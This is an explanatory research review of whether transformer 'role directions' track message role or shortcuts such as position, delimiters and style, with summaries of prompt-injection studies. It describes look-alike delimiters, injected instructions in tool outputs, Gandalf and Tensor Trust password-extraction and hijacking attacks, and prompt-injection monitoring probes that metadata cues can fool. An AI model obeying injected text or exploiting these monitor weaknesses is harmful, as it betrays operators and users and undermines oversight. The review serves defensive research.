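# Position and delimiter shortcuts behind apparent role directions in transformers

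## How a transformer is told who is speaking

In a conversation with a large language model, each message has a label called its role. System messages hold the operator's standing instructions, user messages hold what a person types, and assistant messages hold the model's replies. Tool messages hold the output of a web search, a file read or another program. Models that write out their thinking before they answer also have a reasoning role. Roles matter because developers train models to give instructions in some roles more weight than instructions in others. But a transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all of these models, usually has no separate input for each role. It takes one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words, each with a number in the model's vocabulary), so any information about who wrote what must be in that sequence.

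Researchers have found role directions in transformers. These are directions in the network's internal activity that separate texts by role. It is not yet known whether they track the role itself or something that usually accompanies it, such as how early a text appears in the prompt. The answer has some practical importance for prompt injection, in which a command hidden in untrusted text takes control of a model. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) traces these attacks to models treating text as if it had a different role.

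### From messages to numbered tokens

Chat software stores a conversation as a list of messages, each with a role and a text. Before the model runs, a chat template, a fixed set of rules, turns the list into one token sequence. *Chat templates*, a guide to Hugging Face's Transformers library, describes the resulting chat as "still just a sequence of tokens". In the typical template that Lambert (2026) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the code first emits a token that marks the beginning of the text. For each message, it then emits a start marker, the name of the role, a line break, the text and an end marker. Finally, it opens an assistant message and leaves it empty, and the model replies by continuing the sequence.

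Take a very short conversation. The operator's system message is "Answer in one word", the user asks "Weather in Tokyo", a weather tool returns "sunny today", and the model replies "Sunny". Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Role Separation*, print the layout of Llama-3 models, in which a three-token header opens every message. Add a tool message to that layout, count each word as one token, leave out the line breaks and the assistant's call to the tool, and the conversation comes to 27 tokens. The begin-of-text token has position ID 0. The others have these:

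| Role of the message | Header-opening marker (special) | Role name (plain word) | Header-closing marker (special) | Text (plain words) | End-of-turn marker (special) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| system | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4–7 | 8 |
| user | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12–14 | 15 |
| tool | 16 | 17 | 18 | 19–20 | 21 |
| assistant | 22 | 23 | 24 | 25 | 26 |

A position ID is the number a model uses to locate a token in the sequence. The IDs normally keep counting up across messages rather than restarting at each one. A delimiter is the full token sequence, including the role name, that a template uses to open or close a message. Positions 1 to 3 hold the opening delimiter of the system message.

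The markers inside a delimiter are special tokens, vocabulary items that only the chat template can insert. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) explains that if a user or a web page supplies the characters of a marker, the tokenizer splits them into several plain tokens. The role name isn't protected in this way. The token "user" at position 10 is an ordinary word that could appear in any essay about software, and it names a role only because a header-opening marker comes right before it. OpenAI's published token numbers for harmony, the conversation format of its open-weight gpt-oss models, show the same arrangement. The markers for the start of a message, the start of its content and the end of the message are numbers 200006, 200008 and 200007, while the role name in a sample sequence is number 173781, well outside that range.

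Templates differ a lot, even between closely related models. Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B share a base model, but Mistral's template brackets the user's messages while Zephyr's names each speaker. Gemma-2-9b-it has no system role, so Wang and colleagues had to add one to its template for their experiments. In harmony, a tool message carries the name of the tool where other messages carry a role name. Reasoning and final answers both carry the name "assistant", and a separate channel label tells them apart. A direction that separates reasoning from answers in gpt-oss may therefore come from quite different tokens than it would in a model with dedicated reasoning tags.

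### What happens to the tokens inside the model

A transformer represents each token as a vector of numbers, called its activation, which has 4,096 entries in Llama-3-8B. Each layer in turn computes an update and adds it to the vector, and interpretability researchers call the running sum the residual stream. The vector for "Tokyo" represents little more than the word at first, but later layers also hold information added from the context, which may include the role of the message.

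Attention moves information between tokens, and in chat models only from earlier tokens to later ones. At each layer, the model computes a query from a token's vector and a key from each earlier token's vector. The better the query matches a key, the more of that earlier token's content attention adds to the later token. Suppose the activation of "Tokyo", at position 14, carries information about its role beyond what the word itself suggests. Attention must have moved that information from the role name at position 10 or from another token that indicates the role.

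According to Edelman and colleagues, the correct way to find the current speaker's role is to go back to the most recent marker that opens a message and take the role name immediately after it. They point out that a transformer with two layers can do this. The first layer can record which role names come right after an opening marker, and the second can let every later token look up the latest of those names. But they argue that training on real conversations often does not produce this circuit.

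Attention alone captures little about word order, so models add a position encoding. Llama models, like many others, rotate queries and keys by an angle that grows with the position ID, so the match between two tokens depends on the difference between their IDs. A token's match with the begin-of-text token therefore varies with its distance from the start. The network could use this to separate early text from late text without using any delimiter.

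The begin-of-text token also attracts a surprising amount of attention, a tendency that Xiao and colleagues described in 2023 and called the attention sink. The usual explanation is that attention weights must add up to one, so when a component has no useful information to retrieve, its weight must still go somewhere harmless, and the first token is always available. Wang and colleagues suggest that this makes pretrained models very good at marking the initial tokens, but that the models are worse at marking delimiters because pretraining text contains so few of them. This is a guess that they did not test with an experiment on attention.

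To look for role in the activations, researchers train a linear probe. For each role *r* the probe has a weight vector *w<sub>r</sub>* and an offset *b<sub>r</sub>*, and it converts a token's activation *h* into probabilities:

P(*r* | *h*) = exp(*w<sub>r</sub>* · *h* + *b<sub>r</sub>*) / Σ<sub>k</sub> exp(*w<sub>k</sub>* · *h* + *b<sub>k</sub>*)

Such a probability is a role score. Ye and colleagues call the score for reasoning CoTness, after "chain of thought", and the scores for user and tool text Userness and Toolness. Systemness is the equivalent for system text. For any two roles, such as system and user, the log of the ratio of their scores is (*w*<sub>system</sub> − *w*<sub>user</sub>) · *h* plus a constant. The difference between the two weight vectors is therefore a role direction, and an activation further along it has a higher ratio of Systemness to Userness.

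This formula has no term specific to roles. Training finds whatever direction separates the examples, so if all the system examples are near the start of the prompt, a direction that encodes position will be enough to separate them from the rest.

### Which role outranks which

In 2024 Wallace and colleagues proposed the instruction hierarchy, a rule for which instruction a model should obey when instructions conflict. In its short form, system outranks user and user outranks tool. Harmony has a longer ranking, from highest to lowest: system, developer, user, assistant and tool. (Its developer message does the job most people associate with a system prompt.) According to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, the company gives every policy and instruction an authority level and tells the model to prioritize the higher level when they conflict.

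*IH-Benchmark* (2026) distinguishes instruction following, which concerns whether a model satisfies a given instruction, from the instruction hierarchy, which concerns which of two conflicting instructions prevails. A model could carry out individual requests very well and still be very poor at choosing between conflicting ones.

*Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) ranks instructions by privilege, which it defines as the level of trust that the system or its designer assigns to their source. It observes that existing work reads this level from the role label. This is usually harmless because the label and the source agree, but they can differ. For example, Anthropic's API carries structured tool results inside user messages, yet *When Context Gets Root* (2026) classes those results as tool-level. This report therefore uses "role" for the label on a message and "source authority"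 for how far a model should obey the message given where it actually came from.

### Why ordinary conversations cannot settle the matter

In the 27-token conversation, three different rules assign the words at positions 4 to 7 to the system. The correct rule looks up the role name after the last opening marker. Another rule assigns everything before position 9 to the system. A third goes by wording alone, because "Answer in one word" sounds like an operator and "sunny today" sounds like a weather service. A probe that follows any of these rules would get a perfect score on this conversation, and testing it on a million more conversations of the same shape would not show which rule it follows.

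In real conversations, system prompts vary in length, so position 500 belongs to the system in one prompt and to the user in another. But the cues are still correlated closely enough that it is hard to tell which one a model uses. Ye and colleagues describe tags and style as "perfectly correlated" in role-labelled conversations. Edelman and colleagues think that the correct mechanism and many incorrect ones would all determine role almost perfectly on ordinary training data. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) point out in *Position, Role or Label?* that studies of behaviour face the same difficulty. The source of an instruction sets its position, role and label all at once, so a benchmark that only checks whether the model follows the higher-ranked source cannot show which of the three was responsible.

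Researchers need prompts that do not occur naturally to separate the cues that indicate a role. In a matched-text design, they place identical text under different roles, which rules out wording as an explanation but may not rule out position. A crossed design varies delimiter, position and style independently.

The real delimiter does not count as a confound. Ye and colleagues define a token's role by the tags that enclose it, and the template conveys role through the genuine special token and the role name after it. A role direction that responds only to genuine delimiters is therefore responding to the right thing.

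Position, style and look-alike delimiters can each change while the source of a text stays the same. If an operator adds two thousand words of background at the top of a system prompt, its last line moves to a position where user text normally appears, but that line is still the operator's. A user can write in the clipped tone of a system prompt without becoming the operator. A web page can contain a look-alike delimiter, which is ordinary text that resembles a delimiter but reaches the model as plain characters, and everything after it is still part of the web page. A model or probe that relies on cues like these has learned a shortcut, which is a feature that predicts a text's role in the training data but does not determine that role.

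Message order falls between a real signal of role and a position shortcut. Wang and colleagues count relative order and the delimiters as invariant signals of role, and task type and distance from the start of the text as spurious ones. That is reasonable for their experiments, which use one system message followed by one user message. It applies poorly to an agent's session, where user messages and tool outputs may alternate for hours and knowing which came later is little help in telling them apart, so it is safer to treat order as a position cue.

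Even a direction that responds only to real delimiters may represent which delimiter came last rather than authority. Suppose a template places a tool result under the user's role name. A direction for the latest role name would group the result with the user's text, whereas a direction for source authority would group it with other tool output. In most conversations the two directions would give the same readings, so high accuracy on such data is not evidence that a direction represents authority rather than the latest role name.

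### Decoding, use and obedience

Studies in this field often conflate three questions that need separate evidence. The first is whether a probe can decode role from the activations of text outside its training set. The second is whether the model uses the information the probe decodes. The residual stream can contain information that no later layer uses, so researchers need to intervene by altering the activation along the probe's direction and checking whether the output changes. The third is whether a model that identifies the role correctly also obeys the hierarchy.

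Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, tested eight models on 41 pairs of conflicting constraints, using a program to check which constraint each reply met. Llama-3.1-8B followed the system message in only 0.10 of the conflict trials, but the researchers could still read a signal for resolving such conflicts from its activations. Probe accuracy alone did not determine whether an intervention succeeded, since the geometry of the readout also mattered. The signal concerns how the model chooses between two instructions, which is not quite the same as role, so the results are limited evidence about role directions in particular. They do show that disobedience is poor evidence that a model lacks a signal, and that even when a probe reads the signal accurately, this is little reason to expect that intervening on it will work.

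Behaviour is just as hard to interpret when a model disregards the system message. Laddha and colleagues scored nearly 1.9 million replies from 14 open-weight models. A policy sent first, in the system or developer message, lost most of its conflicts with later lines in every Qwen model, but won most of them in gpt-oss when that model acted at all. The Qwen models might misidentify which line came from the system, or they might represent it correctly and favour whatever came last. Earlier experiments moved instructions between roles and often found the output unchanged. Ye and colleagues likewise argue that these outputs cannot distinguish a model that gets the role wrong from one that gets it right and ignores the ranking. Activations might, if the direction under study tracks role and not a feature that usually accompanies it.

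## Testing whether a probe reads role or something that travels with it

The simplest way to build a role probe is to record the model's activation at every token in real conversations, label each token with the role of its message, and fit a classifier. Such a probe can be almost perfectly accurate, even on new conversations, without using the delimiters, because position and style also predict role in real conversations.

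### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a probe's score for a token is the log of the ratio of Systemness to Userness, and that this score is the sum of contributions from three cues. The numbers here are invented.

score = *a* + 0.5*D* + 2.0*P* + 1.5*S*

*D* is 1 if the last delimiter opened a system message and 0 if it opened a user message. *P* is 1 near the start of the prompt and 0 later. *S* is 1 for operator-style text and 0 for user-style text. Let *a* be −2.

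Ordinary system text has all three cues and scores 2.0, while ordinary user text has none and scores −2.0. A researcher who looks only at ordinary conversations sees a gap of 4.0 but cannot tell how much each cue contributes. Weights of 4.0, 0 and 0 would fit the data just as well, and a probe with those weights would respond only to the delimiter.

A crossed design adds the combinations that ordinary conversations lack. The last column assumes that system and user are the only roles.

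| Delimiter | Position | Style | Score | Systemness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| system | early | operator | 2.0 | 88% |
| system | early | user | 0.5 | 62% |
| system | late | operator | 0.0 | 50% |
| system | late | user | −1.5 | 18% |
| user | early | operator | 1.5 | 82% |
| user | early | user | 0.0 | 50% |
| user | late | operator | −0.5 | 38% |
| user | late | user | −2.0 | 12% |

Rows that differ only in delimiter are 0.5 apart, those that differ only in position are 2.0 apart, and those that differ only in style are 1.5 apart, so the design recovers each part of the gap. It also exposes mistakes by the probe, which makes no errors on ordinary conversations. The probe gives a Systemness of 82% to a user message that opens the conversation in an operator's tone, and 18% to a real system message that comes late and sounds chatty.

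If the effects of the cues add up, four of the eight rows are enough to find the weights: one baseline row and one for each cue changed by itself. But a delimiter might, for example, affect a real model only near the start of the prompt. Researchers need the other rows to test whether its effect is the same early and late.

Linguists face a similar problem with grammatical roles such as subject and object. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) gives the example of sentences that all have the form "The subject verbed the object". The second word is always the subject, so the theory that a network tracks word order and the theory that it tracks grammar make the same predictions. Their predictions differ only when the sentences vary in structure.

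Chat models do not always allow every combination. Laddha and colleagues used a nearly crossed design in their study of behaviour. They kept the wording of an operator's policy fixed and sent it either in the real system message or as labelled text in a user message, before or after a competing instruction. This gives four layouts, but the Qwen 3.5 chat template rejects a system message that does not come first, so those models have only three.

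Their results also show how a comparison of roles can accidentally change something else. When the task was to call a tool or write a file, a policy sent first won less often in the real system message than as labelled user text. This happened in all 26 configurations of model and thinking mode, by about 6 to 49 percentage points. The chat templates also write the tool definitions into the system or developer turn, so the policy was next to those definitions when it was in the system message and after them when it was in the user text. In formatting tasks, which offered no task tools, the drop did not appear in any of the 26 configurations, so the system role alone may not explain it.

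### Placing identical text in every role

Crossing the cues in the test data shows what a trained probe responds to. Researchers can also control the cues in the training data, which gives the probe less opportunity to learn a shortcut. Ye and colleagues did this with a matched-text design, and most details of their recipe block a particular shortcut.

For each model, the researchers sampled 250 passages of 1,024 tokens from C4 and Dolma3, two large pretraining datasets. The passages are ordinary documents, not conversations. The researchers made a copy of each passage for every role (system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool) and wrapped it in that role's delimiters. This produced about 1,250 sequences, or 1.28 million tokens. Because every role has the same passages, the probe cannot use their wording to tell the roles apart.

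The researchers trained the probe only on the tokens of the passage, excluding all delimiter tokens, including role names and line breaks. Otherwise, part of the probe's accuracy could have come from recognising the word "user" inside the delimiter, which would not show how the model represents the text that follows.

Controlling for position was harder because many reasoning models nest the reasoning inside the assistant message. Text in the reasoning role goes between thinking tags, and text in the assistant role comes after the closing tag. If the thinking block before an assistant passage were always empty, the probe could learn how far each token is from the thinking tag, so Ye and colleagues filled the block with random text of varying length. This pushed the assistant passages to later positions, so they added matching filler at the start of the sequence for all the other roles.

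Suppose the filler is 60 tokens long. The assistant copy has an opening delimiter, a thinking tag, the filler, a closing tag and then the passage. The user copy has the filler, the user delimiter and then the passage. The passage starts at about the same position in both. The researchers discarded the filler's activations.

They fitted a separate multinomial logistic regression, the probe defined above, at each layer of interest. They chose the strength of its regularization, a penalty on large weights, by trying values from 10<sup>−4</sup> to 10<sup>3</sup>. Unless they state otherwise, their results come from the middle layers.

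Ye and colleagues accept a probe only if it is accurate on neutral passages held out from training and also identifies roles in real conversations, even though it was not trained on any. They reason that a probe that succeeds on the artificial data but fails on real conversations has probably learned some quirk of the artificial data. When they scored a two-turn conversation about gardening with gpt-oss-20b, the average CoTness of the reasoning was 85%, the average Userness of the user's messages was 74%, and the average Assistantness of the replies was 96%. They report that every probe in their later experiments met both criteria.

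The criterion about real conversations is weaker than it looks, because position and style again vary with role in those conversations. Matched training keeps these cues from affecting which direction the probe learns, but the model may still represent an early position or a certain tone partly along that direction. In the invented example, the weights of 2.0 for position and 1.5 for style could belong to a matched-text probe. Ye and colleagues found that their probes respond strongly to position and style, and they interpret this as a finding about the model, not a fault in the probe. Either way, a high score on a normal conversation could come from any of the cues.

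### What accuracy on matched text can establish

Guessing among five roles gives an accuracy of 20%. The copies of a passage differ only in their delimiters and in where the filler sits, so if a probe scores well above 20% on held-out passages, the delimiter has very likely affected the activations of the tokens after it.

The probe's high accuracy is a real but modest finding, because attention could produce it just by copying the latest role name forward. The same method might work nearly as well on passages that follow arbitrary tokens unrelated to roles. High accuracy therefore does not show that the model treats the passage as a system message by giving it more weight than a user message.

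The probe also cannot have learned to follow source authority over delimiters, because its labels come from the delimiters and its training data contains no cases where the two disagree. If researchers added a tool result that an API delivers inside a user message, this method would label it "user". Testing whether the model recognises it as tool output requires a different experiment.

### Changing one cue at a time

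After training a probe, researchers can change a prompt and check whether the score changes. The table gives the predicted Systemness of an operator's instructions in a system message. The row on look-alike delimiters instead gives it for text in a user message. Each column assumes the direction tracks only one thing.

| Change | Source authority | Delimiter | Position | Style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
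| Strip the template and keep the text | Falls, unless the wording reveals the source | Falls | Hardly changes | No change |
| Swap in another template that the model knows | No change | Falls | Hardly changes | No change |
| Move the message and its delimiters later | No change | No change | Falls | No change |
| Shift the position IDs and keep the tokens in order | No change | No change | Falls | No change |
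| Insert a look-alike system delimiter before the text | No change | No change | Hardly changes | May rise |
| Shuffle the role labels and retrain the probe | Accuracy falls to chance | Accuracy falls to chance | Accuracy falls to chance | Accuracy falls to chance |

Several of these changes separate position from the other cues, but only the template swap clearly separates source authority from the delimiter. Even then, the two templates should use different role names. If both contain the word "system", a direction that tracks the most recent role name would still work after the swap and look like a direction for authority.

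The swap also requires a model that has learned both templates. To most chat models, another model's format markers are plain characters, so inserting them tests look-alike delimiters rather than real ones. A limited search of preprints found no published experiment that trains a role probe on one chat template and tests it on another. In the closest experiment, Ye and colleagues used probes for gpt-oss-20b's own format to score text after headers from 14 other models' formats. Those headers appeared in a web page the agent had fetched, so they never served as genuine delimiters.

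Even if someone ran the experiment, a fall in accuracy would be hard to interpret, because a model may encode the same kind of information along different directions in the two formats. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports evidence of this for probes that separate true statements from false ones. With control prompts that did not ask the model to assess truth, truth directions still emerged consistently, but in most layers they had low cosine similarity to the directions found without a prompt. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.) To check for this with roles, researchers would have to train a new probe on the second template. If the new probe works and the old one doesn't, the model encodes role in both templates but not along a shared direction.

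Moving a message also changes the text that comes before it. Shifting the position IDs avoids this because every token keeps its neighbours. However, in Llama and other models that rotate queries and keys, only the differences between IDs matter, so adding 500 to every ID in the prompt does nothing. The researcher has to open a gap instead, for example by leaving the begin-of-text token at 0 and adding 500 to every later ID in the conversation about the weather in Tokyo. The word "Answer" would then be 504 positions from the start instead of 4, but still 2 positions from its role name. If its Systemness fell, the cause could not be the wording or the delimiter, but it could be the gap itself, since a model may behave oddly when the IDs jump in a way that was rare in training.

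Unlike the other controls, shuffling the labels checks the evaluation itself. An activation has thousands of entries, so a probe with enough freedom can fit even random labels on its training data. If a probe trained on shuffled labels also did well on test data, something would be wrong with the evaluation. But this control can't detect a shortcut that works in both the training and test data, because shuffling breaks the shortcut's link to the label along with any other pattern that predicts it.

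Shuffling labels is more informative when it is done within each position. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) examines probes that predict which hidden states from a chain of thought will work when researchers patch them in elsewhere. States from earlier in the chain work more often, so a probe could succeed by reading position alone. One control gives all the states at a given position the same random label, which a probe can learn only by recovering the position. Another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, which keeps the relationship between position and label but removes any other relationship between the states and their labels.

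The test measures how far the real probe's AUROC exceeds the control's. AUROC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing. Against the control that shuffles labels within positions, the average advantage was 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, and all 50 probes in the main analysis beat the control. Those probes were not about roles, but the method would apply directly to role probes. Researchers could shuffle system and user labels among tokens at the same position and report how much better the real role probe does.

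### Lessons from probes for injected instructions

Researchers have documented these problems more thoroughly for probes that monitor agents for prompt injection. Like role probes, these are linear classifiers on activations, so they give some idea of how much of a high score can come from the wrong cue. However, they detect injected instructions rather than roles, so their error rates are not estimates for role probes.

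Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, tested six open models in AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates banking, office, Slack and travel applications. In the standard evaluation, positive cases are moments when the agent has just read a tool output containing an injected instruction, and negative cases are other moments from the same attacked runs. The two groups therefore also differ in when they occur and in how much text the agent has just read.

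To test how well these differences alone can identify injections, the researchers built a metadata baseline, a classifier that never sees the model's activations. It uses four numbers that describe the position in the conversation (the step number, the count of messages so far, the count of tool outputs so far, and whether the latest message is a tool output) and three lengths (those of the prompt, the latest tool output, and all tool outputs together). This baseline reached an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98, and the four position numbers alone reached 0.80 to 0.86. The standard probes scored 0.97 to 1.00. Because the baseline comes close without any information about what the text says, the probes' high scores alone don't show that they detect injections from the content.

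Kale and Vishwanath then built harder test cases. One was the clean twin, which is the same moment of the same task in a run with no injection. To check this pairing in four of the models, they replayed the clean runs with the injection added, and in 85 to 89% of pairs the result matched the attacked prompt token for token. Another was the harmless look-alike, which has the same formatting as the attack but contains an innocent notice, such as a meeting moved to another day. It differs from a look-alike delimiter, although it tests a similar weakness. They also included ordinary instructions to a human reader, and injected requests without the special formatting. Against clean twins, the metadata baseline fell to between 0.65 and 0.75.

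To fix this, they added matched negatives (clean twins and harmless look-alikes labelled as safe) to the training data. They also added other moments from clean runs, and some attacks in plain text so that formatting alone would not predict the label. The table shows the median percentage of cases that the probes flagged at the default threshold. "Seen" means new tasks in the applications used in training, and "new" means applications absent from training.

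| Test case | Standard probe, seen | Matched negatives, seen | Standard probe, new | Matched negatives, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean twins (should not be flagged) | 80% | 17% | 70% | 6% |
| Harmless look-alikes (should not be flagged) | 98% | 11% | 94% | 10% |
| Harmless instructions to a person (should not be flagged) | 90% | 33% | 82% | 15% |
| Plain-text attacks (should be flagged) | 98% | 96% | 95% | 58% |

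The improved probe also uses a slightly different classifier, but this explains only a small part of the improvement. When the researchers trained that classifier on the standard data, it still flagged 59% of clean twins and 95% of look-alikes in the seen applications. The timing of the added examples mattered a lot. In a separate comparison, adding clean twins cut false alarms on twins from 57% to 22%, while adding the same number of clean moments from other positions cut them only to 45%. A larger and more varied training set is not enough if position still predicts the label. The last row shows that the improved probe misses many more plain-text attacks in applications it has not seen.

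Kale and Vishwanath also trained a simple classifier on word counts from the latest tool output, with no access to the model. With matched negatives, its AUROC against clean twins in the seen applications was 0.99, compared with 0.98 for the probe. So even after they removed the position shortcut, a classifier using only text could do the task as well as one using activations. The matched-text role probe has a clear advantage in this respect, because its passages are identical across roles and a classifier that sees only the passage can do no better than guess.

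Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, had earlier found a more extreme case in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads screenshots as well as text. They used 80 recorded web-browsing sessions, 20 of them for testing. The probe's AUROC was 0.705 for injections in a page's text structure and 0.771 for injections in tool outputs. A baseline using four metadata numbers scored 1.000 on both. That perfect score is partly built into the setup, because one of the numbers is the difference in length between the prompt and its clean version, which is zero for every clean step and positive for every injected one. A monitor on live traffic could not use that number, but the result still shows that the test can be passed without understanding the text.

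Metadata did not fully explain the probe's performance. On injections that appeared as a banner on the screenshot, the baseline scored 0.614 and the probe scored 0.998. When Li and colleagues trained the probe on shuffled labels, its AUROC on the real test labels was 0.492, so the result passed the usual check for memorisation. They then replaced the banner text with gibberish of the same length, in the same font, position and colour. The probe still scored 0.998 at separating screenshots with these banners from clean ones, but it scored 0.489 at separating malicious banners from gibberish ones, which is no better than guessing.

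The probe did somewhat better against banners with harmless instructions, at 0.718, so it may have picked up a little of the meaning. These figures are imprecise because there were only 20 test sessions, and the range for the comparison with gibberish is 0.327 to 0.647. Still, the experiment shows that a metadata baseline and a shuffled-label check are not sufficient, because neither could reveal that the probe mostly responded to the presence of a banner with text on it.

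Similar baselines for role probes are scarce. Ye and colleagues included some when they tested whether role scores predict which of two conflicting instructions gpt-oss-20b follows. Each of their 160 prompts had one instruction in the system message and the other in the user message. A regression on the ratio of Systemness to Userness predicted whether the model would follow the user's instruction with an AUROC of 0.74, compared with 0.59 for the number of tokens, 0.60 for the average size of the activations, and 0.52 for shuffled labels. The role scores therefore contain information that length does not. They might still reflect the wording of the instructions, since some requests could both sound more like a user and be easier to follow. A text-only classifier like Kale and Vishwanath's would help test this.

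Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, controlled the prompt format more tightly. They adapted the role probe to Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B-it and compared 2,000 injections per model with 1,000 harmless prompts. Every prompt had the same system message, followed by a user message with a task and some external content. For injections the model obeyed, Systemness separated attacks from harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.822 in Qwen and 0.802 in Gemma. For injections it ignored, the figures were 0.631 and 0.757.

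The delimiters were the same throughout, so they can't account for these differences. Gupta and Tembey acknowledge that wording, length, source or type of attack might. They also replaced some failed attacks with strengthened versions that succeeded, and in Gemma these make up 234 of the 569 successful attacks. The comparison between successful and failed attacks is therefore partly a comparison of different wordings.

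## Distance from the start of the text as a stand-in for the system role

Wang and colleagues found that models they had fine-tuned gave text near the start of the prompt the authority of the system role. They worked with GPT-3.5, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9b, which all date from 2024 or earlier, and used a particular kind of training, so their results may not describe current models. Ye and colleagues later reported a similar pattern in the activations of gpt-oss-20b.

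### Refusing the operator and the user alike

Training data for resisting prompt injection typically has the malicious instruction in the user's message in every example. A model can do well on such data by learning to recognize the wording of attacks, without using roles. Standard tests would not reveal this, because their attacks are in the user's message too.

To separate the two explanations, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on data modelled on the instruction hierarchy and gave it 50 prompts from ten domains, including finance, law and healthcare. Each system message describes a kind of request the model must refuse and gives the exact wording of the refusal. The user then makes a request of that kind. The researchers also added an instruction to drop the restriction, placing it just before the request in the user's message in one version of each prompt and at the end of the system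 message in the other.

An operator may lift a restriction that the operator imposed, but a user may not. A model that relies on roles should therefore refuse when the user tries to lift the restriction and usually comply when the system message lifts it. Before fine-tuning, GPT-3.5 refused 100% of the time when the user tried to lift it and 74% of the time when the system message lifted it. After fine-tuning, those rates were 99.8% and 99.2%, a gap of about three replies in 500, with ten replies sampled for each prompt.

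So the security training made the model safer by the usual measure but nearly erased the difference between the roles. The model may have learned to refuse whenever an override appeared, whoever wrote it. But it may still have been able to tell the roles apart. A system message that imposes a rule and then cancels it is odd, and a cautious model might refuse even if it had identified both lines as the operator's. The 26-point gap before fine-tuning is also hard to attribute to role alone, because moving the override from one message to the other changed its position from right before the request to right after the restriction.

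### Training on harmless text and testing on attacks

Wang and colleagues then designed a test that a model could not pass by memorising attacks, because the training data contained none. They limited it to prompts in which the system message holds an instruction and the user message holds only data for that instruction. They left out prompts in which users may also give instructions, because a failure on those could mean either that the model confused the roles or that it didn't notice that the system and user instructions conflicted.

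The training set had about 2,300 samples based on 50 system instructions, such as summarising, translating or checking grammar. GPT-4 wrote user messages that could pass for either data or an instruction. In one sample, the system instruction is to say whether the answer to a question would be a fact, an opinion or a hypothetical, and the user's message is "What if humans could live forever?" The correct reply is "Hypothetical", and a model that discusses immortality instead has treated data as an instruction.

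The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on this data and later repeated the main experiments on Gemma-2-9b-it. They adjusted only the matrices that compute queries and keys, so training could change which tokens attend to which but could not directly change what attention copies between them.

For the test, the system message told the model to grant access only to a user who supplied the right password. The attacks came from Gandalf and Tensor Trust, two online games in which players try to trick a model. Some were meant to extract the system message, and others to gain access without the password. The table shows how often Llama handled the attacks correctly. The last column gives results for a second training set, explained below.

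| Attack set | Before fine-tuning | Original training data | Training data with swapped samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gandalf, summarisation | 10% | 90% | 94% |
| Gandalf, ignore | 0% | 86% | 94% |
| Tensor Trust, extraction | 4% | 33% | 96% |
| Tensor Trust, hijacking | 4% | 33% | 72% |

Among the attacks that still worked after training on the original data, Wang and colleagues found one that took the form of a grammar check. It resembled the tasks that system messages had set during training, and the model carried it out even though it came from the user. So although training produced a large improvement without showing the model any attacks, this may not mean that the model had learned to tell the roles apart.

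They then swapped the contents of the system and user messages in their validation data. A model that relies on role should answer differently after the swap, because a different text now has the system role. The replies stayed largely unchanged (the researchers give no figure). The model had apparently learned to treat certain kinds of task as instructions wherever they appear, which is a shortcut based on wording.

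The second training set added samples with the contents swapped, so that the kind of task no longer predicted the role. Accuracy rose on all four attack sets, most of all on the Tensor Trust extraction attacks. Extra training does not seem to explain the gain, because Llama's training on the new data stopped after about 1,000 samples (500 steps at the stated batch size of two), while its training on the original data went through all 2,300.

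The swapped samples broke the link between task type and role, but the system text still came first in every sample, close to the begin-of-text token. A model that used position instead of delimiters to identify roles would also make no mistakes on this training set.

### Moving the key instruction away from the start

In the training and test prompts, the system message contained only the instruction that defined the task, which Wang and colleagues call the key instruction. Real system messages usually contain more, such as a sentence about the assistant's character or background on the company. The researchers therefore added general sentences unrelated to the task before or after the key instruction.

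On the Gandalf summarisation attacks, the fine-tuned model became much more vulnerable when these sentences came before the key instruction, and was affected much less when they came after it. On some other attack sets, sentences placed after the key instruction did more harm than they did on Gandalf, but still less than sentences placed before it. Both placements add the same text to the system message, so the extra length can't be the main problem. A model that relied on delimiters would have identified the key instruction as part of the system message in both cases.

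The researchers also used a simpler test in which the correct answer is always "Yes" or "No" and the user's message is designed to make the model begin with an unrelated word. They measured the logits (the model's raw scores for possible next tokens) for "Yes", "No" and the attacker's word. With nothing inserted, the attacker's word scored far below the other two, and accuracy was 100%. The first inserted sentences sharply raised its score and lowered those of "Yes" and "No", reducing accuracy to below 50%. Further sentences caused a slower decline.

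According to Wang and colleagues, the model gives special weight only to the text closest to the beginning. When that text is a general remark about being an assistant, it includes no guidance on what to do with a password. The key instruction and the user's attack both come later, so the model gives them about equal weight and often follows the attack.

Inserted sentences add distance, but they are also instructions, so the key instruction is no longer the first one in the prompt. A model that obeyed the first instruction, at whatever distance, would fail in the same way. To rule this out, the researchers tried two other changes. In one, they inserted "empty" tokens, such as line breaks, which carry no instruction. In the other, they left the text unchanged and raised the position IDs of the key instruction, so that the model computed attention as if the instruction were further from the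 initial tokens.

Accuracy fell gradually in both experiments as the distance grew, whereas the first inserted sentences had caused a sudden drop. This suggests that distance accounts for part of the accuracy lost when sentences are inserted, and that the rest may come from the sentences being instructions. Of the three changes, the shift in position IDs isolates distance best because it adds no tokens. Empty tokens have no meaning, but they still take up attention and make the prompt unusual.

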